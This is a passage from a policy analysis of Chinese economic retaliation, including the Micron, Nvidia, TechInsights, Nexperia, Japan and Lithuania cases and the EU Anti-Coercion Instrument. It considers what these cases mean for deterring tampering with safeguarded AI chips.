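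On 2 May 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued its first order forbidding compliance with specific American sanctions, which applied to five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), Chinese citizens and organisations may not recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions. A foreign bank's Chinese subsidiary therefore risks breaking Chinese law if it refuses payments for one of the five companies, while a bank that handles the payments may lose its access to dollars.

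Many firms probably try to avoid punishment by obeying American law and giving a commercial reason for withdrawing, such as high costs or a shortage of stock. Chinese officials can then have trouble proving the real reason. This excuse would be harder to use for governed chips, because the Chip Security Act would make exporters report suspected tampering to Washington. If Washington published a report, Beijing would have evidence against the firm.

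### Micron

China's most damaging action against an American chipmaker was a security review of the memory-chip maker Micron, and it used none of these five instruments. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened the review on 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its own limits on exports of chipmaking equipment. On 21 May the regulator announced that Micron's products had failed and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence.

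About a quarter of Micron's revenue came from customers with headquarters in China. In June 2023 the company told investors that about half of that, or roughly an eighth of its worldwide revenue, was at risk. Micron stayed in China and that month promised to invest 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its packaging plant in Xi'an. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop selling server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered.

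China could manage this because Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese memory makers could supply most of the same buyers. Beijing has continued to cite security as a reason to exclude foreign products. In January 2026 it told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, and that August it opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

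### Nvidia and the alleged backdoors

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would let H20 sales resume, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track or control a chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to include tracking, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch.

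Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In August Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the company could ship H20s worth $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth. Kress blamed both politics and growing competition in China. The Chinese government's wish to promote domestic chips may have mattered more than any fear of spying.

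The regulator acted before any American law required tracking, and against a chip that Nvidia said had no tracking. A governed chip would report its location, so the same accusation against it would be partly true. Beijing would have less reason to object to a read-only service such as Fleet Intelligence than to the licence check that Representative Foster wants, because a chip that will not run without American approval has the kind of remote control the regulator described.

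A company that builds safeguards could lose the Chinese market as a result. Beijing might refuse to admit governed chips, and then people in mainland China could tamper only with smuggled ones. The safeguards would still be useful in Malaysia or the Gulf. Beijing might instead admit the chips and describe disabling the safeguards as protection against espionage.

Under Decree 835, the State Council's legal department could declare an American reporting requirement improper and forbid data centres to cooperate with it. A Shanghai operator that blocked its chips' location signal would then be obeying Chinese law. Beijing has not issued such an order for chips. If it did, Washington would no longer need intelligence to show that the Chinese state was responsible, but any punishment would target a public policy that Beijing had committed itself to defending.

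### TechInsights and the people who find the evidence

TechInsights, a Canadian company, buys electronic products, takes their chips apart and sells reports on who made them and how. In October 2024 it found a processor made by Taiwan's TSMC inside an AI product from Huawei, which US rules bar from buying such chips. A few weeks later the US government told TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. On 3 October 2025 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's newer AI chips.

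Six days later, on the day it announced its wider rare-earth rules, Beijing put TechInsights on the Unreliable Entity List along with more than a dozen other organisations, including some TechInsights subsidiaries. MOFCOM accused them of military cooperation with Taiwan, malicious remarks about China or helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The listing barred TechInsights from trading with China or investing there, and people in China from doing business with it or giving it data. TechInsights is privately owned and has published no figure for its losses.

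TechInsights can still buy Chinese products in other countries and take them apart. But it loses Chinese customers, and employees or informants in China take a greater risk by helping it. The warning may matter more to larger laboratories and auditors, which often earn far more in China than TechInsights did and could decline work on Chinese chips.

Checking for tampering inside China would be even harder. Article 13 of Decree 834 lets officials act against anyone who gathers supply-chain information there in breach of Chinese law. According to CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security*, the article ties such work to existing prohibitions and adds no new one. China had already punished an American data company in 2023 for allegedly collecting sensitive information about Xinjiang and supporting American sanctions. Its August 2026 retaliation also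 suspended American agencies' factory inspections for Chinese certification bodies. Nvidia's plan to check customers' sites after delivery would need people willing to do similar work.

Unlike the threat of retaliation against governments, punishing the people who detect tampering weakens deterrence by reducing *p*, the chance of detection in Iklé's inequality, before any government has to decide on a penalty. In the earlier example, the violator would gain 0.3*L* from tampering but expected to lose 0.72*L*. If fear among auditors cut the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.6, and fear among officials cut the chance of punishment from 0.8 to 0.45, the violator's expected loss would fall to 0.27*L*, less than its gain.

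Washington has some ways around this. Government laboratories have no Chinese sales to lose and could examine chips seized from smugglers. Automatic location reports don't require an inspector to visit, although an operator can block them. A missing report is weaker evidence than a physical examination of the chip, and allies could dispute it more easily.

### Ten American firms in June 2026

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", which limits their access to American defence contracts. On 22 June China's Ministry of Commerce put ten American firms on its export control list, and the Ministry of Finance barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing's defence division. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions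 on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes both measures as a likely response to the Pentagon's list.

The ten included drone makers and two companies central to Washington's effort to replace Chinese rare earths, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. According to FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), they have received $550 million and $1.6 billion in federal investment respectively. Both had already moved away from direct Chinese suppliers, and neither reported any immediate disruption. But MOFCOM also forbade anyone in any country to supply them with dual-use goods of Chinese origin. An Australian or Malaysian company that sells Chinese-made equipment to MP Materials could lose its own supplies from China.

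That ban could matter even if MOFCOM never enforced it. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on China, thinks the uncertainty alone could discourage investment in American rare earths. Investment would fall gradually, as partners chose other projects. Beijing kept its broader mineral controls suspended, so FDD went too far when it declared the pause in the minerals dispute over. Analysts quoted in NTU's *Beijing restricts exports to US rare earth, defence firms* (2026) considered the response measured, and one noted that MOFCOM had spared Nvidia and the other big chipmakers.

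Two of the Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list, Alibaba and the drug-services company WuXi AppTec, sued in American courts within about two weeks of the announcement. The law firm Arnold & Porter knew of no legal challenge to the Chinese measures when it wrote. The American firms had few legal options because most of China's laws let them appeal only to the officials who had punished them.

### How much the punishments have hurt

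Many listings cost their targets almost nothing. Lockheed Martin sells weapons to Taiwan and has no comparable business in China to lose. Arnold & Porter notes that the June 2026 measures concentrated on defence, where US-China trade was already minimal, and that the procurement ban exempted American-funded companies operating in China. Boeing's civil business was also unaffected, and the company won its Chinese order for 50 jets five months later.

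A firm that sells little in China can still depend on Chinese parts. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio had few Chinese customers but bought its batteries from a supplier in China. It had to limit customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. A company that makes safeguards for chips could be vulnerable in the same way if it relied on China for a single component.

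The largest losses came where the target had big sales in China and Chinese buyers could switch to other suppliers, as with Micron. Beijing is more cautious about companies whose products it cannot replace. It has not put Nvidia on any of these lists, even after accusing the company of building backdoors, and it has allowed some purchases of Nvidia's chips. ASML, TSMC and the makers of chip-design software are probably safer still, but a firm that only supplies safeguards or audits has no such protection.

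Beijing can also trade away its listings in negotiations. According to the White House, China agreed in the Busan deal to suspend or remove the retaliatory listings of American companies it had made since March 2025. It listed ten more companies eight months after the deal.

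## Retaliation against US allies: the Netherlands and Japan

American chip controls depend partly on the Netherlands and Japan, which limited their own exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. A penalty for tampering would probably need their help too, because a state that lost its supply of American chips would try to buy the machines to make its own.

An ally that helps impose a penalty can be an easier target than the United States. Beijing can punish it without ending the trade truce, and most allies have fewer chokepoints to retaliate with. An ally also gains less from the penalty. Slowing China's military use of AI benefits the United States and all its partners, but Chinese retaliation can fall on just one of them. In the earlier model, a government that counted only half the benefit as its own would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, down from 35 per cent, unless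 others promised to share the damage.

### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes transistors and other basic components. These are far simpler than AI chips, but cars need them for headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes (ClickOrlando, 2026). The company grew out of Philips, and the Chinese electronics firm Wingtech took it over in 2019. Factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut, package and test the chips. Before the dispute, one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70 per cent of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

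The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also owns Wingtech, according to court papers described in *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (Dutch News, 2025). The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 then extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia after a 60-day grace period. On 30 September, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order let him block company decisions that could damage Nexperia's production or expertise, but it did not transfer ownership.

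The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs gave its reasons in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). It had evidence that Zhang was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled, and that Nexperia planned to close or shrink its European sites. Separately, on 1 October, several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. The court suspended Zhang the next day and later placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The judges criticised, among other things, an order for $200 million of wafers from another of Zhang's companies, about three times what Nexperia needed.

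Sources disagree about how much the American rule influenced the order. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) makes the order's timing, one day after the rule, central to its account, and China Daily emphasised the same sequence. But *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025), a timeline the minister sent to parliament in December, dates the ministry's first warnings about Zhang to 18 September and the decision in principle to 25 September, four days before the rule appeared. Karremans also told MPs that no other country had pressured him.

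The rule may still have contributed, because both sides expected it. The ministry had warned Nexperia in early June that new American restrictions could hurt its business. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions, according to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, its summary of its February 2026 ruling. Karremans was therefore probably responding to changes Zhang had made because of the American threat.

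### China's export block and the car industry

At a meeting on 4 October, Chinese officials told the Dutch that an export control aimed at Nexperia would take effect that day. It required the company's plants in China to get licences to supply their customers. China retaliated even though the Dutch had told Beijing about their order as soon as they issued it four days earlier, to avoid a surprise, and had described it as a measure against one executive's conduct.

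The control applied to one company, but it affected car factories in several countries. Nexperia's customers did not know whether or when licences would come. According to the ministry, they ran short of chips and some stopped production. No published account gives the total loss.

The company's internal split made the shortage worse. On 18 October Nexperia stopped paying its Chinese staff and cut their access to its systems (Caixin Global, 2025), and the Chinese business broke away from headquarters. The Dutch side also stopped sending wafers to China, saying that the Chinese plants had not paid for them. Beijing therefore could not restore supply through licences alone. In November, after China had begun to grant exemptions, the European carmakers' association warned that the problem would last as long as wafers could not reach China, according to a letter from the House Select Committee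 on the CCP Democrats (2025).

### Whether the Dutch gave way or traded

The first relief came from the Busan deal between the United States and China. A White House fact sheet announced on 1 November that China would let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports. China's commerce ministry announced exemptions from its export ban on 4 November, and the German car-parts supplier Aumovio soon received one. According to *China lifts ban on Nexperia chip exports* (Shubhendu, 2025), the Dutch had offered to pause their order if chip exports resumed. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called this a constructive step in response to China's "show of goodwill".

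Laurens Dassen, an opposition MP, saw the order's suspension as a retreat. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, he pointed out that Karremans had told *The Guardian* he "would do it all again", then suspended the order less than a week later.

The order of events supports calling it a trade, since China moved first and the Dutch attached conditions. Karremans made the suspension depend on China continuing to issue licences to all countries and on the chips arriving. Nexperia must still tell him if it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites. He also told MPs that he was keeping the order in reserve (Karremans 2025, *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia*). But the terms were uneven, because the Dutch got back a supply they had before 4 October, while Beijing kept its licence requirement and granted exemptions on request.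 Either government could restore its measure, but a Chinese official could do so for one customer at a time and without an announcement.

The Dutch were able to suspend the order mainly because the court was still keeping Zhang out and denying Wingtech most of its votes. Karremans acknowledged that the court was an imperfect substitute, because it protects the company's interests and his order protected the public's. A government that suspended a penalty for tampering might have no such protection left, unless prosecutors had a separate criminal case against the people involved. Court cases can continue while ministers negotiate, and a minister can truthfully tell Beijing that he does not control the courts.

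The Dutch also gained when Washington suspended the whole Affiliates Rule at Busan, because they had been seeking an exemption from it for Nexperia. They could not have counted on the suspension when they acted.

### Two courts, one company

The dispute over ownership has since moved into Chinese courts. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). It demanded 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and asked the court to reverse the Dutch measures or give it Nexperia for nothing. Wingtech treats both the minister's order and the Amsterdam rulings as discriminatory foreign measures, so the executives now face a claim in China for obeying a Dutch court. In August the Dongguan court froze Nexperia assets worth about 2.1 billion yuan.

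Talks on a settlement have failed so far. The Dutch court's administrators proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of the rest. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) reports that Wingtech called this expropriation, and that the Dutch side is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries. On 2 November the Dongguan court barred several Nexperia managers and companies from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day for violations.

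Nine days later the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw its claims from the Chinese court and not to enforce that ban. Wingtech could pay up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The company plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China. The dispute has also badly hurt its business. Its revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and it made a loss, compared with a profit a year earlier.

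Each half of Nexperia is trying to operate without the other. The Chinese business has found its own wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. The Dutch side is adding capacity elsewhere, including a $300 million expansion in Malaysia, and the Chinese business accuses it of planning to source 90 per cent of production outside China, according to Jacobs, in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. Karremans had defended his order as a way to preserve mutual dependence, with wafers made in Europe and packaging done in Asia. If both sides succeed, Europe will have less to fear from another export block, but China will also have less reason to refrain from one.

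### Japan's punishment over Taiwan

China's restrictions on Japan in 2026 arose from a dispute over Taiwan rather than chips. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be "a situation threatening Japan's survival", which could lead to a military response. Beijing demanded that she retract the remark. It cut flights, warned its citizens against travelling to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes, and the commerce ministry cited her "erroneous" comments as the reason (Liu, 2026, *China bans certain rare earths and other exports to Japan*).

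The restrictions soon affected civilian companies. From 9 January, China restricted exports of heavy rare earths, and of the strong magnets that contain them, to Japanese companies. Exporters and a person familiar with Chinese decisions told *The Wall Street Journal* that officials had stopped reviewing licence applications for Japan, affecting all of Japanese industry (Mint, *China deprives Japan of rare-earths supply, escalating dispute*). On 24 February, the commerce ministry barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities that it said supplied Japan's military, according to The Straits Times' timeline.

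China restricted mineral exports to Japan selectively. It exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan in the first months of 2026, and shipments of some intermediate forms of tungsten fell to zero in January and stayed there, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), a Bloomberg report from June. Yttrium exports were about 1 per cent of their 2025 volume. China kept exporting light rare earths, which it does not put under export control. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* describes the stalled goods as mainly defence-related, but car factories also use tungsten tools. In January the Nomura Research Institute estimated that a year of restrictions could cost Japan about $17 billion.

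Beijing could use export licences against Japan without breaking the Busan truce, which left the licensing rules of April 2025 in place. Bloomberg thought the measures were designed to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. The same method would work just as well against a single US ally in a dispute over chips, and makers of chipmaking equipment need yttrium.

The Japanese case is weaker evidence of how likely Beijing would be to use this power over chips. Chinese leaders claim Taiwan as their territory and have treated Takaichi's remark as interference in their internal affairs. They may accept more economic damage over Taiwan than over tampering with a processor.

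### What Japan learned from 2010

China had put similar pressure on Japan in 2010, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Bloomberg writes that China ordered an embargo, and it considers the 2010 restrictions more sweeping than those of 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* instead describes major disruptions and adds that China denied targeting Japan. The jump in rare-earth prices that Camba cites does not show whether China targeted Japan, because any fall in Chinese exports would have raised prices for every buyer.

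Beijing could not deny its restrictions as easily in 2026 as in 2010. It had a licensing law, which it had lacked in 2010, and it had published the ban on military sales and the names of the 20 entities. It had not announced the wider delays, but monthly figures for each metal made them easy to see.

After 2010 the Japanese government supported new suppliers and companies invested in recycling, with uneven results. Recycling has helped with tungsten. Mitsubishi Materials gets about 70 per cent of its supply from scrap and wants to reach 100 per cent by 2030, and Sumitomo Electric has also turned to scrap. Stockpiles gave companies more time. Diversification has helped much less with heavy rare earths, because nearly all processing still happens in China. Japan is the second-largest maker of rare-earth magnets, but it buys much of the raw material from China. Its efforts on light rare earths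 are untested because Beijing did not restrict those shipments.

Japan has held its position, but the restrictions have put it under growing strain. Takaichi refused to retract her remark, though she promised not to repeat it. By June Sumitomo Electric's chairman, Masayoshi Matsumoto, was telling Bloomberg that Japan would need talks with Beijing if the restrictions continued. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Tokyo had asked Washington for help getting the curbs eased because of a possible yttrium shortage. China's foreign ministry replied that the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). Fifteen years of preparation let Japan resist for most of a year, but it still needed Chinese supplies.

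### How freely a smaller state can act

Neither government abandoned its main aim. Zhang is still suspended, and Takaichi has not taken back her words. Karremans told MPs that before issuing the order, his government had recognised that it was sensitive for relations with China and had gone through possible scenarios. Expecting trouble therefore didn't stop him. But when an MP asked whether he had assessed the risk of Chinese export measures, he answered only in those general terms, so he may have expected a milder response.

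The Dutch also had a strong reason of their own to act, because they believed Europe was about to lose its last factories for this type of chip. Tampering with an American processor in a Chinese data centre would not threaten any Dutch factory, so the Netherlands would gain less from joining a penalty for it. That gain would also be harder to explain to a carmaker whose production line had stopped.

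Secrecy weakened the Dutch position. Karremans told few people about the order in advance because a leak could have sped up the transfers he wanted to stop. Germany and Britain learned of it on the day he issued it, and the European Commission soon afterwards. European partners later expressed support, but he had been unable to arrange spare supplies or a joint response beforehand. A tampering case based on intelligence would limit consultation in the same way, and allies who first heard of the evidence on the day of the penalty would have little time to prepare for retaliation.

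Both countries ended up relying on Washington for relief. The Dutch got their chips back through a deal between Trump and Xi, and Japan sought American help with its minerals. Allies therefore have reason to worry about American retreat as well as Chinese retaliation. Washington dropped the Affiliates Rule six weeks after issuing it, while Nexperia's customers were still short of chips and its owner was preparing for a long legal fight. Before agreeing to stop ASML from servicing machines in China as part of a penalty for tampering, a minister would want to know how long the United States intended to keep its own part of the penalty in place.

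## China's pressure on Lithuania and the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Beijing told the Dutch government that it was restricting Nexperia's exports, and it published its ban on military sales to Japan, but it announced no trade sanction when it put pressure on Lithuania in 2021. Lithuania is an EU member with 2.9 million people and little trade with China. Lithuanian exporters could not get their goods through Chinese customs, and companies elsewhere in Europe came under pressure to stop buying from them. Beijing denied responsibility for either. The EU later adopted a law for responding to such pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but has never used it.

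### Customs entries that vanished

In 2021 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw officially from a forum China had set up with Central and Eastern European states, according to Andrijauskas's *An Analysis of China's Economic Coercion Against Lithuania*. It also agreed to host a Taiwanese Representative Office, which opened in Vilnius on 18 November. Taiwan's other offices in Europe and the United States use the name of its capital, Taipei, which avoids suggesting that Taiwan is a state. China downgraded diplomatic relations with Lithuania and suspended consular services.

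At the start of December 2021, Lithuanian exporters discovered that the Chinese customs system no longer listed their country as a place of origin, so they could not file customs forms. Lithuania reappeared a few days later but disappeared again on 8 December, according to Table.Media's *Lithuania once again disappeared from the customs system* (2021).

China also put pressure on Lithuania through companies in other countries. Lithuania's foreign ministry said China had told firms to cut all ties with Lithuania or lose the Chinese market, according to Table.Media's *China continues to tighten the screws for Lithuania* (2021). According to the Warsaw research centre OSW, the pressure reportedly affected Siemens, Bosch and Continental. Continental, a German maker of tyres and car parts, was the largest investor in Lithuanian manufacturing, with about €190 million in the country. French customers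 told Lithuanian textile firms they would stop buying from them unless the firms resolved the problem, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania reappears on China's customs systems, unclear for how long*. The main German industry association called the Chinese action a trade boycott that Europe should not tolerate, but also criticised Lithuania for failing to coordinate its Taiwan policy with the EU.

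On 24 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the reports about the customs system and the multinationals were untrue, according to Global Times' *EU official’s ‘China customs not clearing Lithuanian parts’ untrue, irresponsible* (2021). The denial was hard to believe because China's own trade figures showed that imports from Lithuania in December 2021 were 91.4 per cent lower than a year earlier, the South China Morning Post reported.

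Lithuania exported €300 million worth of goods to China in 2020, according to CCAS's *CHINA-LITHUANIA*. If that was a typical year, a 91.4 per cent fall would cost exporters about €23 million a month. *Political and Economic Logic of Beijing's ‘Sanctions’ against Lithuania* (2022), from the Taiwanese defence institute INDSR, reports that China took only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports and supplied about 5 per cent of its imports, so the economy as a whole could bear this. These figures leave out indirect losses. When a German carmaker drops a Lithuanian supplier to protect its sales in China, the loss appears in Lithuania's trade with Germany.

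### Help from Taiwan, the United States and the EU

In early 2022 Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund for the region and a $1 billion joint credit programme. Lithuanian officials say the support fell short of their expectations, according to The Standard's *Lithuania threatens to revoke Taiwan office status to mend China ties*. Taiwanese direct investment has grown significantly since 2021, but Lithuania's economy ministry still considers the total modest.

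The EU condemned the pressure and brought a legal case against China, which the United States supported, but this help could not replace lost customers. In December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, plans to present a solidarity mechanism for member states facing economic coercion, according to *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper by Lukas Schaupp for GTPO, a European trade-policy institute. Lithuania could have used such a mechanism five years earlier.

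### A complaint about a measure nobody had written down

The EU took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 27 January 2022 by requesting consultations with China. It had to prove that China had adopted a measure China had never published and said did not exist. This became slightly easier from February 2022, when China formally restricted some Lithuanian goods on health grounds.

In January 2024, USTR's *U.S. Third Party Executive Summary* pointed out that several kinds of restrictions had all followed the opening of the Taiwanese office. It suggested that the judges could treat the unwritten measure as established if the facts showed that China's decision had legal effect inside China.

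The EU suspended its WTO case against China twice, the second time in January 2025, when the Commission noted that trade between Lithuania and China had improved. EU lawyers had apparently not found enough proof of continuing restrictions, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. The EU ended the case without a ruling on 1 December 2025. Agence Europe's *EU closes WTO dispute over Chinese restrictions on Lithuania* (2025) reported the Commission's reason, which was that Lithuanian exports to China had returned to similar levels to those before the dispute. Lithuania did not object, but its foreign ministry pointed out that China still restricted five categories of Lithuanian exports and had sanctions on two Lithuanian banks, according to Via Baltica.

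The case lasted almost four years and produced no ruling. A country that retaliated in the same way against a penalty for tampering could expect a similar delay, and its victims would have to prove both the tampering and the retaliation while it denied them.

### Lithuania's change of course

Lithuania did not give way while the trade restrictions were at their worst. In November 2023 the foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, said the economic coercion had ended (Taipei Times, 2023), and the office still had its original name. Lithuania then expelled three Chinese diplomats in late 2024. China has had no diplomats in the country since May 2025 because Lithuania declined to accredit new ones, according to Daily Baltic's *Sinkevičius says talks pave way to restore diplomatic representation* (2026).

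The change began under Inga Ruginienė, who became prime minister in September 2025. In February 2026 she called the decision to host the office a mistake and said that Lithuania had "really jumped in front of a train and lost" (The Straits Times, *China open to talks with Lithuania after apparent change in Taiwan stance*). By the end of June, Lithuania's leaders wanted to normalise relations within six months (Samoškaitė, 2026, *Why Lithuania’s China reset may be harder than for other countries*).

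On 7 September the chairman of the Lithuanian parliament's foreign affairs committee said that Lithuania was not considering a new name for Taiwan's office in Vilnius. On 24 September the foreign ministry gave the office's head an informal document asking her to change the name by 1 October. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office* (2026) reports that the ministry offered an investment agreement and talks on avoiding double taxation in return. Taiwan refused. In late November President Gitanas Nausėda said that the government could act alone, and the prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, said he was considering revoking the office's legal status. The president's adviser took a softer position on 1 December, saying that Lithuania wanted a different name but did not want to close the office, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay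 under a new name* (2026).

The office had therefore kept its name as of early December 2026, but the government no longer wanted it to. Trade losses do not explain the timing well, because Ruginienė spoke more than two years after Landsbergis had declared the coercion over. The diplomatic freeze probably mattered more. Nausėda called relations with Beijing "practically zero" and said restoring the two missions was his first priority, according to Global Times' *Lithuania reportedly seeks Taiwan island office renaming*. He had also criticised the 2021 decision as uncoordinated, and the Taiwanese money had disappointed him. Jian Junbo, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University quoted in the same article, attributed the change largely to Lithuania realising that its policy had negative consequences.

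Chinese pressure probably contributed by keeping that cost in place for years while the benefits of the policy stayed small. In the earlier model's terms, *B* turned out lower than Lithuania had expected. Beijing could succeed without hurting the country badly, by waiting until a government that had not made the decision was in office. A country that joined a penalty for tampering could likewise resist the first round of retaliation and abandon the penalty after an election. Lithuania's name change still isn't certain, because opposition leaders are fighting it. The Conservatives' leader says a new name would let China claim another diplomatic victory, and the Liberals' leader has not ruled out trying to impeach the foreign minister over it.

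### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) took effect on 27 December 2023, too late to help Lithuania. It defines economic coercion as a non-EU country applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state take, change, stop or avoid a particular act. The measure can be unwritten or a failure to act, as long as it is attributable to a state under international law.

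Tampering with chips would not meet this definition, but retaliating against a state that punished it might. Suppose the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing chipmaking machines in China as part of a penalty, and Beijing withheld minerals until the Dutch relented. The EU could use the instrument to defend the Dutch decision. Beijing could argue that it was acting on a legitimate concern, a factor the Commission and the member states must consider.

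| Step | Who decides | Vote | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Commission | None | Normally four months |
| Finding of coercion | Council of the EU, made up of national governments | Qualified majority | Eight weeks, normally ten at most |
| Talks with the other country | Commission | None | A "reasonable period" |
| Countermeasures | Commission, with a committee of member states | Qualified majority in the committee | Normally in force within three months of adoption |

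The Commission can examine suspected coercion on its own initiative or after a request backed by evidence. Companies can supply information in confidence, which matters to firms that China could punish for helping a foreign government. If the Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm the finding. It must also propose a period, normally no more than six months, for assessing whether countermeasures are justified.

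A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Thirteen governments could therefore block a finding of coercion by abstaining. The governments wanted this vote because the Council of the EU has powers over the EU's external relations, according to a Council negotiating document.

After a finding, the Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks, which can include mediation or a case before an international court. It can adopt countermeasures only if the talks fail, the measures are necessary and they serve the EU's interest as a whole. It then needs the committee's approval, and cannot proceed if there is no qualified majority for or against. Once it has adopted countermeasures, it normally gives the other country a last chance to stop before they apply.

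If each stage took the longest time normally allowed, countermeasures would start about 15 months after the examination opened. The Commission and EU governments could move much faster, because the regulation sets almost no minimum times. China announced most of its mineral controls within three days of the measures it was responding to.

The Commission can choose from ten groups of countermeasures, including tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on investment, banking and intellectual property rights. But the response may not exceed the injury to the EU, which limits *C*, the violator's cost in Iklé's inequality. Suppose a country does €100 million of damage to the EU, and countermeasures would cost it the same amount. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the EU will impose them, its expected cost is €20 million, and the pressure is worthwhile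 if it expects to gain more than that.

The Commission must also suspend its countermeasures for as long as the other country suspends its coercion. A government that switched its restrictions on and off, as happened with Lithuania's entry in China's customs system in December 2021, could force the EU to repeatedly suspend and resume its countermeasures.

### When the EU might have used it

denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, a Macedonian summary of a report by Politico, notes that the EU has never used the instrument despite repeated calls to do so.

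In October 2025, China took two actions that might have justified using the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Its extension of mineral licensing hurt European manufacturers, but it was probably aimed at Washington, and the instrument covers only attempts to change a decision by the EU or one of its members. China's block on Nexperia's exports fits that definition better, because it followed a Dutch government order. But the block directly affected one company, and China began granting exemptions after a month, long before an examination under the instrument would normally have ended. By then, the deal between Trump and Xi had made European countermeasures seem unnecessary.

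Schild's *US Coercion and EU Responses*, a University of Trier blog post written after the EU and the United States published a trade framework in August 2025, describes demands by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as another possible case of coercion that the EU could answer with the instrument. The EU did not use the instrument.

In January 2026 the European Parliament asked the Commission to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument after Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. Parliament can ask for an examination but does not vote on whether coercion has occurred. The EU chose to negotiate, and Trump later softened his threats.

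In autumn 2026 the EU considered tougher measures against China because of a trade deficit of about €1 billion a day. In September, after the press reported a plan for a new EU trade instrument, China's commerce ministry said it would respond resolutely to any discriminatory restrictions, according to Global Times' *China to respond with strong policy toolbox if EU presses ahead* (2026). In talks in October, China promised to limit exports of hybrid cars, open its market to several European products and make rare-earth licences more predictable. Those promises gave governments that preferred negotiation a good argument for continuing it.

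### Does an unused instrument deter?

One defence of the instrument is that it can succeed without being used. The regulation's first aim is deterrence, and a government that decides not to coerce the EU leaves no public record of why. Trump's retreat over Greenland could be an example, since Parliament had called for countermeasures and he could not be sure the Commission would refuse. But he was also negotiating with the EU, so although the threat ended without countermeasures, the instrument may not have been the reason.

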